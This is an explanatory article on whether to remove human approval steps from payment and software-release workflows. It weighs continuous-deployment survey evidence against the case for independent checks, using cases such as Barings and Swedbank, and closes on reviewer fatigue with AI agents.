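# Removing human approval steps from automated business and software workflows

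## What an approval step is and what can replace it

An approval step is a point in a workflow where a person must agree before an action takes effect. Organisations use approval steps for wire transfers, expense claims, loans and software releases, and often require the approver to be someone other than the requester. Banks and software companies have removed many of these steps because work has to wait until the approver responds. Companies that let AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf) act on their systems now face the same choice. Whether removing a step is sensible depends on what purpose it served and whether anything other than a second person can serve it.

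Under the arrangement banks call maker-checker, or four-eyes, the person who prepares an action cannot approve it. Citi, which offers the feature to its business customers, calls the person who creates a request the "maker" and the person who reviews and approves it the "checker". Segregation of duties is the wider principle that no one person controls a sensitive process from start to finish. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook for managers of US federal agencies, separates authorizing a transaction from processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the assets. The two ideas overlap, but a firm can segregate duties without using maker-checker. For example, under the FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls*, a manual for US bank examiners, a loan officer who makes a loan should neither pay out the money nor accept the repayments, which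 keeps duties apart even if nobody else approved the loan.

Separation of duties and dual control come from bookkeeping and cash handling, and are older than the software that now enforces them. In bookkeeping, whoever holds an asset should not also keep the record of it, so that a theft shows up as a mismatch between the two. The OCC's *Internal Control* (2001), a handbook for examiners of US national banks, still gives this rule as the standard example of separation of duties. Under dual control, or joint custody, a vault opens only with two keys, or two parts of a combination, held by different employees. A maker-checker screen does the same job with two logins. The FDIC lists reserve cash, negotiable collateral and unissued traveller's cheques among the items to keep under dual control, and notes that if employees guard their keys properly, only collusion gets around the arrangement.

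### One payment

When a company wires money to a supplier, the first chance to stop the payment is inside the company. Atlantic Union Bank's *Business eBanking Online Wire Transfer User Guide* strongly recommends, but does not require, that one employee create the wire and another give the instruction to transmit it.

The bank must then confirm that the order is genuine. According to *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, an archived guide to bank wire transfers, the usual procedures include code words, call-backs to the customer, and corporate resolutions that name the employees who may send payment orders. Next, an employee in the wire room types the payment message into a terminal, unless another of the bank's applications has generated it. The message goes to a second terminal, where an independent employee checks that it is accurate and that someone with authority ordered it. Only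 then should the bank send it to the Federal Reserve Bank for processing. Two people are still required when the terminals fail and the bank has to place the order by telephone. Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Fedwire® Offline Services as a Limited Contingency Tool* tells banks to have two authorized people ready, because the same person may not both originate and verify the transfer.

A second person can stop this payment at the customer's desk, on the call-back or at the second terminal, all before the message leaves the bank.

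Straight-through processing, which means handling a transaction from order to settlement without manual intervention, takes people out of that chain. IBM's *What is straight-through processing?* gives the example of a grocer whose inventory system notices that tomatoes are running low and orders ten boxes. The supplier's system checks the price, the stock, the delivery address and whether the grocer has paid its earlier bills. It later sends an invoice, which the grocer's system pays. People still do the loading, driving and shelf-stocking, but none of them approves the purchase. IBM, which sells software for this purpose, calls the method "aspirational", and firms measure how close they have come with an "STP rate". IBM defines this rate both as the share of the process that is automatic and as the share of transactions that go through automatically. The second definition is more useful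 here because it also shows what share of transactions somebody still has to handle.

### One software change

To change software, a developer edits a copy of the code, tests it, and asks colleagues to accept it into the main version. In many organisations, a change advisory board (a committee outside the development team) must then approve the change before it goes live. Continuous deployment removes this step and any other manual release decision, so every change that passes the automated tests is released.

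At Amazon, the last human approval of a code change comes before it joins the main version, when a member of the team must review and approve it. The engineer Clare Liguori describes the process in a June 2020 article, which Amazon's cloud-computing arm reprinted in a filing to the US standards agency NIST (AWS, 2021). The pipeline, the software that carries the change to customers, blocks any code that nobody has reviewed. It builds the code, tests it, and runs it in several trial environments. It then installs the change on a single machine or a similarly small unit, which handles at most about ten percent of a region's requests. The change then goes to the rest of that region and to further regions in waves of increasing size, with a wait between waves. The whole process takes about four or five business days by default, usually with no one watching.

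What Amazon removed, then, was the decision to release. The maker-checker rule is still there, several days upstream, and it carries more weight than it used to, since reviewers must now also judge whether the change has enough tests and monitoring and whether the team could safely undo it. A close relative of the method, continuous delivery, keeps a person at the end: in the usage that DevPath's *Demo*, a training course, teaches, someone must still approve the move to production. (Liguori uses both terms for the same pipelines, so the label alone is a poor guide to whether a firm has kept the step.)

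### What an approval does

An approval can serve at least four purposes, and much of the disagreement about removing approvals comes from people having different purposes in mind.

An approval step can catch mistakes, as when a wire-room verifier spots a wrong account number or a code reviewer finds a bug. This takes knowledge and attention. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, guidance from a research programme that surveys software teams, questions whether committees have the knowledge, since people far from a change may not understand what it will do. The OCC warns that even well-trained staff with good intentions get distracted, careless, tired or confused.

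An approval step can deter fraud. The FDIC holds that the possibility of fraud falls significantly when two or more people process a transaction. The checker's independence matters much more than their expertise, because a thief must deceive or recruit even a checker who barely understands the payment. Two employees can still collude, and for that reason GAO concedes that segregation of duties cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025) tells banks not to rely on any single control against fraud, but adds that fraud is easier where duties are not separate.

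An approval also establishes who committed the organisation to the action and who is responsible for it. The OCC wants an appropriate level of management to authorize every transaction above a set limit, with two signatures. *Approval workflows*, guidance from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, describes systems that send higher-value claims to a named approver. It warns that without such routing, staff may get leave or overtime without their manager knowing.

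Finally, an approval leaves evidence. DORA observes that compliance managers typically need proof that someone authorized every change. Auditors look for this proof by checking that each request in a sample of completed ones was approved. The Serious Fraud Office says they should also confirm that nobody can bypass the step, even under pressure or coercion.

An approval step can easily do some of these jobs without doing the others. A manager who approves forty invoices without opening any of them still completes the file and is answerable for the approvals. The approvals might also deter a dishonest clerk, since the manager could open an invoice tomorrow. But the manager has caught no mistakes. Arguments that such approvals are useless, or that they are indispensable, usually consider only one of the four jobs.

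### Before, during and after

The second person can also be involved at different times. With approval before the action, nothing happens until that person agrees. With a veto during a waiting period, the action goes ahead unless someone objects. With review afterwards, the reviewer can only correct what has already happened.

With a veto, work goes ahead after a waiting period unless someone objects, so inattention lets it through instead of stalling it as an ignored approval request would. Graphite, a company that makes code-review software, began holding each release in a staging environment (a copy of the site for internal use) before passing it on to customers. A few days later, a bug made half of the staging site unusable. A colleague noticed within 60 seconds, and the team paused the pipeline while it worked on a repair. The company estimates that the fault would previously have taken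 half an hour or more to undo, with customers blocked in the meantime. This is a single incident reported by the company itself, and anyone who opened the site would have seen the fault. A subtler bug could have gone unnoticed during the waiting period.

Review after the fact is also an accepted control, and banks have long used it. The FDIC wants systems to print a report whenever someone adds or removes a hold on an account, so that a person not involved in the activity can read it. It also recommends that every bank employee be away for two consecutive weeks a year, because embezzlers usually need to be present to keep their records straight. In software, Forsgren, Humble and Kim argue in *Accelerate* that segregation of duties allows someone other than a change's author to review it either before or immediately after it enters the shared code.

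Reviewing an action afterward works better when the action can be undone. A team can revert a bad code change minutes after a colleague objects, but finding out at the end of the day that a wire transfer went to a thief helps much less. GAO says the speed of correction limits how effective this kind of control can be, and it tells managers to consider preventive controls first.

### Substitute controls

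A substitute control is a safeguard other than human approval. Five recur across payments and software, and the table compares each with the four jobs.

| Substitute control | Catches mistakes | Deters fraud | Assigns responsibility | Produces evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit | Only those the rule describes, such as an unusual amount | Partly: caps the loss, but a thief can stay below the cap | No | Yes: the rule and its result |
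| Delay | Only if someone or something checks in the meantime | Partly, on the same condition | No | Little |
| Staged rollout | Yes, if the fault shows in the measurements | Little | No | Yes: a record of each stage |
| Rollback | No: it undoes what another control has caught | Little | No | Yes: a record of the reversal |
| Monitoring | Yes, once the effects begin | Yes, by raising the chance of detection | No | Yes |

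Automatic limits are the simplest replacement for an approval step. Securitm's *Control Definition*, a third-party copy of the 2022 security framework of the interbank messaging network SWIFT, suggests that banks restrict payments outside set amounts, and also allows them to hold such payments for separate validation. When payments are held, an approver still reviews them, and the limit only determines which payments need review. The same document warns that fraudulent messages can blend in with ordinary traffic during business hours, and a limit on amounts will not detect those.

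A delay during deployment is useful only if something is monitoring the change in the meantime. Amazon's pipeline waits at least an hour after each single-machine stage and at least twelve hours after the first regional wave, with alarms running throughout. A team may shorten the delay for an urgent fix, but human review then replaces the lost waiting time. The organisation's Principal Engineers, who are very experienced developers, must scrutinise the change, and people actively watch it go out. The pipeline also starts no deployments at night, at weekends or on office holidays, because engineers take longer to respond then.

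A staged rollout releases a change to a small share of machines or users first and widens it only if measurements stay normal. Rollback restores the previous version, and at Amazon it has often begun before the engineer on call starts work on the problem. Both depend on monitoring, which covers only what someone chose to measure. Liguori's sample alarms cover error rates, response times and processor load. A change that copied customer data to an outsider might affect none of these, which is why the fraud column lists so little for rollouts and rollbacks. The two methods also work less well for payments, because a single wire to the wrong account has no smaller first batch in which to catch the error.

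Finding out whether the measurements are the right ones takes work. Slack's *Deploy Safety* describes a quarter spent building automatic monitoring for the part of the system that caused the most change-related incidents. Slack spent another quarter checking that the alerts matched real harm to customers, while people still did the rollbacks by hand.

GAO considers automated controls more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error, and the FDIC says they are generally superior when well designed. But the FDIC's leading example is an automatic hold on a dormant account, which forces the teller to get a second person's approval. Because the software in this example enforces the approval step, the FDIC's statement provides little support for removing approvals.

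None of the replacements in the table can take responsibility for an action. When a spending limit replaces an approver, for example, responsibility for a payment passes to whoever set the limit. GAO requires that changes to information systems go through authorization, testing and independent review, which would also cover a change to the limit. A firm that replaces approvers with rules has therefore moved some of its approval from individual actions to the rules that govern them, and one bad approval of a rule affects every transaction under it.

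### Three ways to remove an approval

Someone can remove an approval step formally by changing the policy or setting that requires it. First Citizens Bank's *Dual Approval* describes a payment system in which the "Auto Approve" setting moves a transaction from "Entered" to "Approved" as soon as a user creates it, before a second person has seen it. A company that wants two people involved in every payment must turn off both this setting and "Approve Own" for all its users.

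Removal by exception lets most cases go straight through and sends only flagged ones to a person. DORA favours this for software, arguing that treating all changes alike leaves reviewers no time for the dangerous ones. The approach works only if the right cases are flagged. Under South Shore Bank's *Payments Approval* guide for business customers, a payment needs a second approver if it reaches a threshold and the business has another person who can approve it. The threshold tracks risk, but the other condition depends on headcount, so even the largest wire from a one-person business skips the check.

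The third form of removal happens in practice, when the approver clicks without looking. The policy stays the same and no setting records the change. The sampling test that auditors use will not find it, because every request still has an approval. The step has stopped catching mistakes, possibly years ago, but the firm may believe it still does. If the firm later abolishes the step formally, its error rate may barely change, but it will lose whatever deterrence and accountability the click still provided.

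## The case for removing approval steps

People who want to remove approval steps from software releases argue that software then reaches customers sooner and breaks less often. They say that changes waiting for approval pile up and are released together, and that large releases are more likely to fail. If so, approval steps cause some of the failures they are meant to prevent. A few web companies began making this argument publicly in 2009, and researchers have since surveyed thousands of software workers to test it.

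### From IMVU to common practice

In February 2009 Timothy Fitz, an engineer at IMVU, a website that sold avatars and virtual goods, published "Doing the impossible fifty times a day", an account of how the company released software. Each time a developer committed a change, the system ran all of IMVU's automated tests and, if they passed, installed the change on the live servers without anyone deciding whether to release it. The tests took nine minutes on 30 to 40 machines and the installation took another six, according to the passages quoted in DevelopSense's *50 Deployments A Day and The Perpetual Beta* (2009). Because the system tested one change while it installed the previous one, a new version could go live every nine minutes.

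The tests now did the checking that a release manager might otherwise have done. Eric Ries, whose previous start-up was IMVU, describes the process in *An Argument for Continuous Deployment* (2024), STVP's transcript of one of his talks. He says that a change took about 20 minutes to reach customers and that most of that time was spent certifying that it was harmless. His example of a harmful change is an employee adding an endless loop to the front page as an April Fool's joke.

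This only works if the tests are extremely reliable. Fitz, quoted in *Continuous Deployment* (2009), counted about 15,000 tests that ran some 70 times a day, or roughly a million test runs a day. Even if each test failed at random only once in a million runs, there would be a false alarm about once a day. The number of tests also kept growing because developers wrote new ones for every feature, as IMVU's technical director later explained (Watte, in *Buildbot and Intermittent Tests*).

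Ries reported in *Why Continuous Deployment?* (Startup Lessons Learned, 2009) that none of his other advice had provoked reactions as extreme as continuous deployment had. Some critics said the method produced low-quality software, and he replied that customers had judged otherwise. That answer is weak because customers who keep paying must find the site good enough, but their payments do not show how often it broke.

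Allspaw and Hammond (2009) made a similar case that June in *10 deploys per day*, a talk about the photo-sharing site Flickr. They started from the fact that changes cause most outages, which is why operations staff say no to developers. A company can respond by discouraging change, or it can allow as much change as the business needs and make each change less risky. Flickr did the second by keeping changes small, logging who had deployed what and when, and using feature flags, which are settings that turn a new feature on or off without another release. But a person still started each release by clicking a button on a web page, according to Pivotal's notes on the talk, so Flickr was not practising continuous deployment in the strict sense.

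Instagram also removed manual approval from its releases. Its release script used to prompt an engineer to accept the proposed version, start a trial on a few machines and then continue to the rest. When things were normal, the engineer just answered "yes" each time, so Instagram automated the answers. At first, engineers turned on this automation only when they were at their desks to watch, but later they stopped watching. The approval had already become a formality, so Instagram lost little by removing it.

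Many companies have since moved in this direction, though few have gone all the way. In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), 69 percent of the best-performing group had automated their deployments to production, compared with 17 percent of the worst-performing group, but automated deployment can still include human approval. In an undated survey in LaunchDarkly's *Release Assurance*, only 10 percent of respondents said that all their changes went out without manual approval. Another 40 percent needed approval only for some high-risk changes, 37 percent for most changes, and 12 percent for every change. LaunchDarkly sells software for controlling releases, but these figures give little support to the case for automation.

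### Why waiting makes releases riskier

If a change advisory board meets once a week, a change that took an hour to write may wait up to 168 hours for approval, as Yates points out in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Meanwhile, other developers finish their own changes, and the board reviews and releases them all together.

Now suppose that each change has a 2 percent chance of containing a fault, independently of the others. If the team releases 50 changes one at a time, each release has a 2 percent chance of failing. If it releases them together, the release works only if all 50 changes work, so the probability that it contains at least one fault is

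1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or about 64 percent.

Waiting to release changes together makes faults harder to find and remove, but it does not add any. Fifty changes contain one fault on average (50 × 0.02) whichever way the team releases them. When a site breaks just after a single change, that change is the obvious suspect, and assertTrue's *Continuous deployment vs. old-school QA* (2009) calls this the main intuition behind IMVU's method. After a release of 50 changes, any of them could be the cause. If only one is faulty, engineers can find it in about six rounds by testing half of the remaining changes each time. But there is a 26 percent chance that the release contains two or more faults, which makes the search harder. Engineers could undo the entire release instead, but then customers would also lose the changes that worked.

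Real changes can also affect one another. Two changes may each work alone but fail together, and 50 changes form 1,225 pairs. Releasing them one at a time does not prevent these failures, but each failure appears when the second change of the pair is released, so engineers know where to start looking.

A backlog of changes also makes approval worse. Yates argues that people review code less carefully the more of it they get, and that boards with a long list end up asking the same two questions about every change: whether it will cause downtime, and whether there is a plan to reverse it. He is a partner of Octopus Deploy, which sells release software and published the argument on its blog, and he gives no measurements of how boards behave. Still, a board that has to cover dozens of changes in one meeting cannot spend long on each.

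A defender of boards can reply that review lowers the 2 percent fault rate. If a board caught half of the faults, a batch of 50 would fail about 39 percent of the time, and customers would encounter half as many faults. This could be worth a week's wait where a single fault is very expensive. The batch argument does not settle the matter by itself, but it shows that waiting reduces safety as well as speed, and that a board has to catch enough faults to make up for this.

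The argument also applies mostly to software. Fifty wire transfers waiting for a manager remain separate payments, so an error in one does not make the others fail. The manager's attention may suffer as a board's does, but the bank can still trace and correct each payment.

### What the surveys found

The best-known evidence comes from the annual surveys that became the DORA research programme. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) analysed more than 9,200 responses from technical workers in 110 countries. The survey covered working practices and four results: how often a team deployed, how long a change took to go live, how long the team took to recover from a failure, and what share of changes failed. Teams that needed outside approval to deploy were considerably slower. Outside approval had no effect on recovery times and reduced failed changes only negligibly. Teams performed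 better when technical colleagues reviewed each other's changes instead.

In *Accelerate*, Forsgren and colleagues drew on these surveys from 2014 to 2017. Approval by a manager or board outside the team was associated with longer lead times, less frequent deployment and slower recovery, but did not correlate with the share of changes that failed. They concluded that such approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all". *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on the book, lists the four arrangements they compared. Teams that sent every change to an outside body did worse, while those that relied on peer review or had no approval process did better. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes made no significant difference.

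That last result does not support approval by exception, the arrangement that most of LaunchDarkly's less restrictive respondents use. It is not evidence against the arrangement either, since "not significant" may only mean that the surveys could not detect an effect.

The 2019 survey, with almost 1,000 respondents, looked at approvals more closely. DORA asked about formal approval by a board or senior manager and, separately, about whether people clearly understood how to get a change approved. Respondents whose organisations had the formal process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low-performing group. Those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It also tested whether more approvals led to slower work, larger and less frequent releases, and more failures, and reported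 that the data supported this.

Other surveys had similar findings. Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report* (2020) found that change management was most effective at firms with much less manual approval and more automated testing. High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found higher success rates at firms with smaller, more frequent releases.

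On this basis, DORA recommends that a teammate review each change during development, and that automated tests and monitoring catch what the reviewer misses. It also recommends automatic limits, such as one that blocks any change that would raise computing costs past a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. The board would stop approving individual changes and instead help teams coordinate and improve their methods. It would still weigh in on decisions such as whether to accept more business risk to launch sooner.

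### More approvals after a failure

After an outage, managers often add another approval. DORA warns that this will make things worse, because changes wait longer and are released in larger batches, which fail more often and more seriously. The next failure then prompts another approval, in what DORA calls a vicious cycle. It tells firms to put their effort into making changes quicker and safer instead.

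A firm with a slow approval process needs a faster route for urgent repairs, and that route is likely to have fewer checks when engineers are under the most pressure. DORA recommends making the ordinary process fast and reliable enough for emergencies too, so that nobody has to skip it.

DORA warns against approvals that hold up all changes, but it still recommends a closer look at high-risk ones. A firm that responded to an outage by adding a reviewer only for database changes, for example, would be following this part of the advice if the review was quick.

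### How much the surveys can prove

The surveys may have the causation backwards. Yates says that companies often set up boards after a series of failed deployments. If so, boards would be more common at troubled firms even if they did no harm. DORA's 2019 survey questioned each respondent once, so it could not show whether the trouble or the board came first. Its model controlled for industry and company size, which matters because large firms did worse and tend to have heavier processes, but it did not control for a firm's earlier failures. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to follow the same teams before and after they gained or lost a board. DORA says it has seen large improvements within months at organisations it worked with, but it gives no comparison with similar organisations that kept their boards.

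The respondents also graded themselves. DORA recruited them through contact lists, social media and word of mouth, and acknowledges that the sample probably leans towards organisations that already know its methods. People who believe boards are a waste of time may remember the delays better than the faults a board caught. The low-performing group made up 12 percent of the 2019 sample, or about 120 people, which is a small base for the 2.6 figure. The statistical link between approvals and performance was also weaker than most others in the model. It passed the usual one-in-twenty threshold for a chance result, while most of the others passed a one-in-a-thousand threshold.

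DORA's failure rates may also reflect the size of releases. DORA asked what percentage of changes to production went wrong. If respondents counted each release as one change, teams with bigger releases would report higher failure rates even if their code was no worse. With a 2 percent chance of a fault per change, a team that releases four changes at a time would see about 8 percent of its releases fail, and a team that releases 37 at a time would see about 53 percent fail. DORA's midpoints for its best and worst groups are 7.5 and 53 percent. Batch size could produce that entire gap, though it is surely not the whole explanation.

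Recovery time is therefore the better evidence that small releases are safer. The best group typically restored service in under an hour, while the worst took between a week and a month. (The best group recovered about 450 times faster if a month is counted as 730 hours. DORA's headline figure of 2,604 mistakenly counts a month as 5,040 hours, though the same report uses 730 elsewhere.) However, many things besides batch size affect recovery time, and Puppet Labs found in 2014 that outside approval made no difference to it.

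The finding that boards do not reduce failures is also weaker than it sounds. In the 2014 survey, the share of failed changes did not correlate strongly with any specific practice, including automated testing. Tests do prevent faults, so a survey that missed their effect could also have missed an effect from boards.

People who retell these results often leave out the caution. LaunchDarkly says the research found worse failure rates with heavy approval processes and that "it actually increased risk". DORA encourages such readings by writing that approval boards "negatively impact speed and stability", although its method measures correlations. A fairer reading is that several large surveys looked for a safety benefit from outside approval and did not find one, but repeatedly linked it to slower delivery. This is a good reason to ask a board for evidence that it catches faults, but it does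 not prove that removing the board would make a particular firm safer.

DORA's surveys linked having no approval process with good performance, but DORA still recommends that a second person review every change. It accepts the principle behind segregation of duties and holds that a colleague's recorded review can satisfy it. The record also gives auditors something to inspect. Peer review can cause delays too. Between 2018 and 2019, the best-performing group's typical lead time rose from under an hour to between an hour and a day, and DORA suspected that heavier code review and approval were a cause.

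The surveys measured speed, recovery and failed changes, but not fraud. Yates claims that boards are bad at spotting fraudulent code and that a knowledgeable colleague is a far better defence. He may be right about a board that barely reads the changes, but a close colleague is also easier to recruit as an accomplice than a committee of strangers.

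## The case for an independent human check

Auditors, bank supervisors and security engineers defend approval by a second person mostly for reasons that DORA's surveys did not measure. They argue that a second person forces a thief to find an accomplice, has knowledge that an automated test lacks, and makes someone answerable for the result. Each benefit shrinks if the second person depends on the first, so these defenders care more about independence than about the number of approvers.

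### Forcing a thief to find an accomplice

Separating duties forces anyone attempting fraud to collude with at least one other user, according to the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*. Recruiting an accomplice is risky. If one employee in twenty would agree to steal, and the thief cannot tell which one, each approach has a 19 in 20 chance of being refused and leaving a witness.

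Security engineers apply the same rule to computers. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder recommended protection mechanisms that need two keys, held by separate people, programs or organisations. Shostack's *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* quotes their explanation that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the information once the keys are separated. This helps even when employees are honest, because a criminal who steals one password, or tricks someone into revealing it, still lacks the other.

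However, thieves do find accomplices. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey of certified fraud examiners, covers 2,402 completed investigations of people who defrauded their employers. Two or more people acted together in 49 percent of the cases. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more.

These figures are consistent with the idea that controls limit what a lone thief can take, but they would look much the same if groups attempted bigger thefts. The second perpetrator may not be the checker, since a buyer who takes bribes has a partner at the supplier. The survey also cannot count the frauds that people did not attempt because they had no accomplice, which are the frauds the argument is about.

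The examiners' views on what went wrong are also mixed evidence. They named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in a third of cases, and someone overriding existing controls in another 19 percent. Organisations that used surprise audits or proactive data monitoring had median losses at least 50 percent lower, but both can work after the fact, so the lower losses are not evidence for approval in advance.

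NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, suggests rotating the job of second approver among several people to make collusion harder.

### Barings

Nick Leeson was both head trader and general manager of Barings Futures Singapore, a subsidiary of a London bank. Barings had authorised him to profit from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka futures exchanges, a strategy its management considered low-risk. Instead he bet on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices. He also controlled the back office, which processed the paperwork for his trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarises the official British inquiry, describes how he used this control to alter the records of his trades and hide the losses in secret accounts.

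Barings' hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, according to the Chancellor's statement in Hansard (1995). They had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed in late February 1995. Closing out the remaining positions raised the total to £927 million, compared with the bank's recorded capital of about £350 million.

Segregation of duties would have put the records in the hands of someone who did not work for Leeson and could compare his reported trades with those on the exchange, without requiring anyone to approve each trade. To keep the losses hidden, he would have had to deceive that person or recruit them. Barings' internal auditors recommended in 1994 that he give up the back office, but the bank did not act. The Reserve Bank of Australia points out that Barings might have survived if it had discovered the losses at the end of that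 year. Roughly £600 million of the losses came in the following eight weeks, and a quarter of the eventual gross losses came on a single day, so a periodic review could easily have come too late.

The bank did lack an approval step in London, where most of the money came from. The Chancellor told Parliament that managers there sent it with "no independent check on the validity of the requests". They generally believed they were lending it to clients, but the apparent loans exceeded £300 million and the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Anyone who examined the supporting information should have found it meaningless.

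Barings also shows the limits of the argument. Another Barings company received daily details of the margin calls (the exchange's demands for money to cover the positions), according to *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. The bank had people who could have checked, but they did not. The inquiry blamed confused management and individuals who failed to do their jobs, as well as the lack of segregation. IIA-Australia, an internal auditors' institute, gives segregation more weight, arguing that its absence undermined any other controls the bank might have had. This is plausible because managers relied on reports that Leeson could falsify.

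Nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities during the whole of 1994. He nominally reported to several managers, and each could assume that another was watching him. A named approver cannot make that assumption. When NIST calls for two people to authorize a change, it holds both of them accountable for it. (Some audit rules turn this kind of accountability into a legal requirement.)

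Drawing on Barings and other cases, the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision found that a lack of segregation of duties had "played a major role" in significant bank losses. It reported this in the *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a draft for supervisors worldwide. The Committee still lists the final version, the *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998), as current.

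### Swedbank and what a test cannot know

An automated test checks only what somebody thought to test. A developer who misunderstands a requirement may build the same mistake into both the code and the test. NIST notes that developers sometimes do not know which business processes depend on the system they are changing.

Swedbank, Sweden's largest banking group by number of customers, had a change advisory board to supply this wider knowledge. In April 2022 the bank had to adapt one of its most critical systems to new EU sanctions against Russia. The system supported 49 important services, including online and mobile banking. On 28 April staff changed it without going through the board and made an error while setting the parameters. *Remark and administrative fine* (2023), a decision by Sweden's financial supervisor, Finansinspektionen, describes what followed.

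The error stopped about 1.7 million deposits to 1.1 million accounts. Almost 960,000 customers saw incorrect balances, as if money had disappeared, and about 160,000 could not make payments. The bank had corrected the balances by early on 30 April, but the repair delayed 2.1 million payments through Sweden's Bankgiro system. It also credited some cash deposits twice, so some customers spent money they did not have and later found their accounts overdrawn. Swedbank did not consider all the technical errors fixed until 4 May.

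The bank's rules required the board to assess the change because it fell outside the normal maintenance window. The board would have had to consider how a failure would affect online and mobile banking, and whether the date clashed with salary payments. The date did clash, because it was when most Swedes receive their pay and settle many of their bills. The staff also had no risk assessment, recovery plan or formal approval. The outside company that built the system had earlier expressed at least uncertainty about the change, but nobody told it the work was going ahead.

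None of Swedbank's controls detected that staff had skipped the procedure. The bank argued that its rules were adequate and that its controls normally worked well, with several layers of staff and auditors checking compliance. Finansinspektionen replied that good procedures are not enough if the bank cannot ensure that staff follow them. It fined Swedbank SEK 850 million, about 12 percent of the maximum of SEK 7.1 billion. It treated the violation more severely because of the bank's size, the number of people affected and an earlier penalty over money-laundering controls. But it found that the violation was neither prolonged nor systematic, and it issued a remark rather than a warning, which is more serious.

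Swedbank's change controls failed to stop this change, and High Scalability's article on the outage argues that such controls don't work. But the board can hardly be blamed for missing an error in a change it never saw. It might not have caught the error even if it had seen the change, because boards review plans and this error happened when someone entered the settings. The board could still have moved the work away from payday and insisted on a recovery plan. Swedbank thought that skipping the procedure had most likely slowed its analysis of the fault and made the damage worse.

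NIST's version of dual authorization comes closer to addressing the error because it requires two qualified people to implement a change as well as approve it. At Swedbank, it would have put a second person beside the one entering the parameters. The bank responded with more training and began building a function into the system to keep staff from bypassing human approval.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

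Suppose each of two checkers misses 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20 percent of the errors that the first missed, so 4 percent of all errors (0.2 × 0.2) get past both.

Real checkers often miss things for the same reason. They may have had the same training, or they may both compare a payment with the same forged invoice. Let q be the share of errors that each checker misses, and β the share of those misses that have a common cause and so affect both checkers. The share of errors that passes both is then roughly

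βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The first term covers errors that both checkers miss for a shared reason, and the second covers errors that they miss for separate reasons. With q = 0.2 and β = 0.5, this gives 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, or about 11 percent. The second checker still catches almost half of the errors that the first misses, but nearly three times as many get past both as when the checkers are independent.

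Adding approvers with the same blind spot helps very little. A third checker who shares it would lower the combined miss rate only from 11 percent to about 10.1 percent, while a third fully independent checker would lower it from 4 percent to 0.8 percent. Making checkers more independent can help as much as making them more skilled. Reducing the share of misses they have in common from a half to a tenth lowers the 11 percent to about 5 percent, and so does halving both checkers' miss rates.

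Attackers make shared failures more common because they look for whatever fools both checkers. Schneider writes in *Schneider on Security* that accidental failures in duplicate computers tend to be independent, but an attack that compromises one computer would likely compromise the others. Similarly, two clerks who both trust caller ID are little better than one against a criminal who can fake it.

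The 20 percent miss rate is only an illustration, and actual approvers may do much worse. The calculation also assumes that people check as carefully in pairs as they would alone. If each relies on the other and misses 40 percent of errors, with half of those misses due to a shared cause and the rest independent, 24 percent of errors get past both. That is worse than the 20 percent that one careful checker would miss.

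### Independence without a committee

The second person checking a change can be a qualified colleague rather than a board or senior manager. The NIST control calls for two people with the skill to judge whether a change is correct, and does not specify their rank or require a meeting. If such a colleague is free, the check may take minutes. Defenders of the check can therefore accept most of DORA's evidence that approval delays work and leads to large, risky releases, because that evidence concerns boards and senior managers.

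Swedbank had time to wait even for its board. The EU had adopted the sanctions two months before the change, and the bank's deadline for reporting under them was still four weeks away.

A check can be weaker when the person being checked outranks the approver. Leeson was the general manager, so back-office staff who questioned his trades would have been questioning their boss. ACFE found a median loss of $475,000 when the perpetrator was an owner or executive, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. Senior people have access to more money, which probably explains part of the gap, but they can also more easily pressure a subordinate into approving something, so approvers need to be able to refuse without being punished.

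Choosing between a teammate and an outsider is harder, because the teammate knows the code better but is more likely to share the author's assumptions. If the first checker misses 20 percent of errors, an outsider whose misses are independent could miss up to 55 percent and still match the teammate in the example above, since 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11. A board that asks the same two questions about every change could well miss more than that, as Yates argues, but a security engineer from another team might not.

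Even defenders of independent human checks want them only for some actions. NIST applies dual authorization only to the components and information that an organisation selects. For example, a bank could require two people to approve a change to the system that posts salaries, but let a correction to its website go live without approval.

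## Why a removed approval might stay removed, and why it might return

When something goes wrong after an organisation has removed an approval step, it can restore the step, add some other safeguard or carry on as before. People hold three views about which it will do. The one-way view is that the step stays gone because the organisation can no longer operate with it in place. The correction view is that losses, lawsuits and regulators bring it back. The cycle view is that the organisation restores the step, then lets it decay until the next failure. Most of the research behind these views concerns factories, transport, drug companies and financial law, so applying it to approval steps takes some inference.

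### The one-way view

Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments a day when it stops approving them individually. A clerk who spends three minutes on each payment can approve 140 in a seven-hour day, so the bank needed eight clerks. If volume then grows to 20,000 payments a day, restoring individual approval would take 143 clerks.

AI agents make the mismatch worse because they act faster than people can review their actions and because a company can run many agents at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that repeated approval requests tire reviewers until they approve by reflex.

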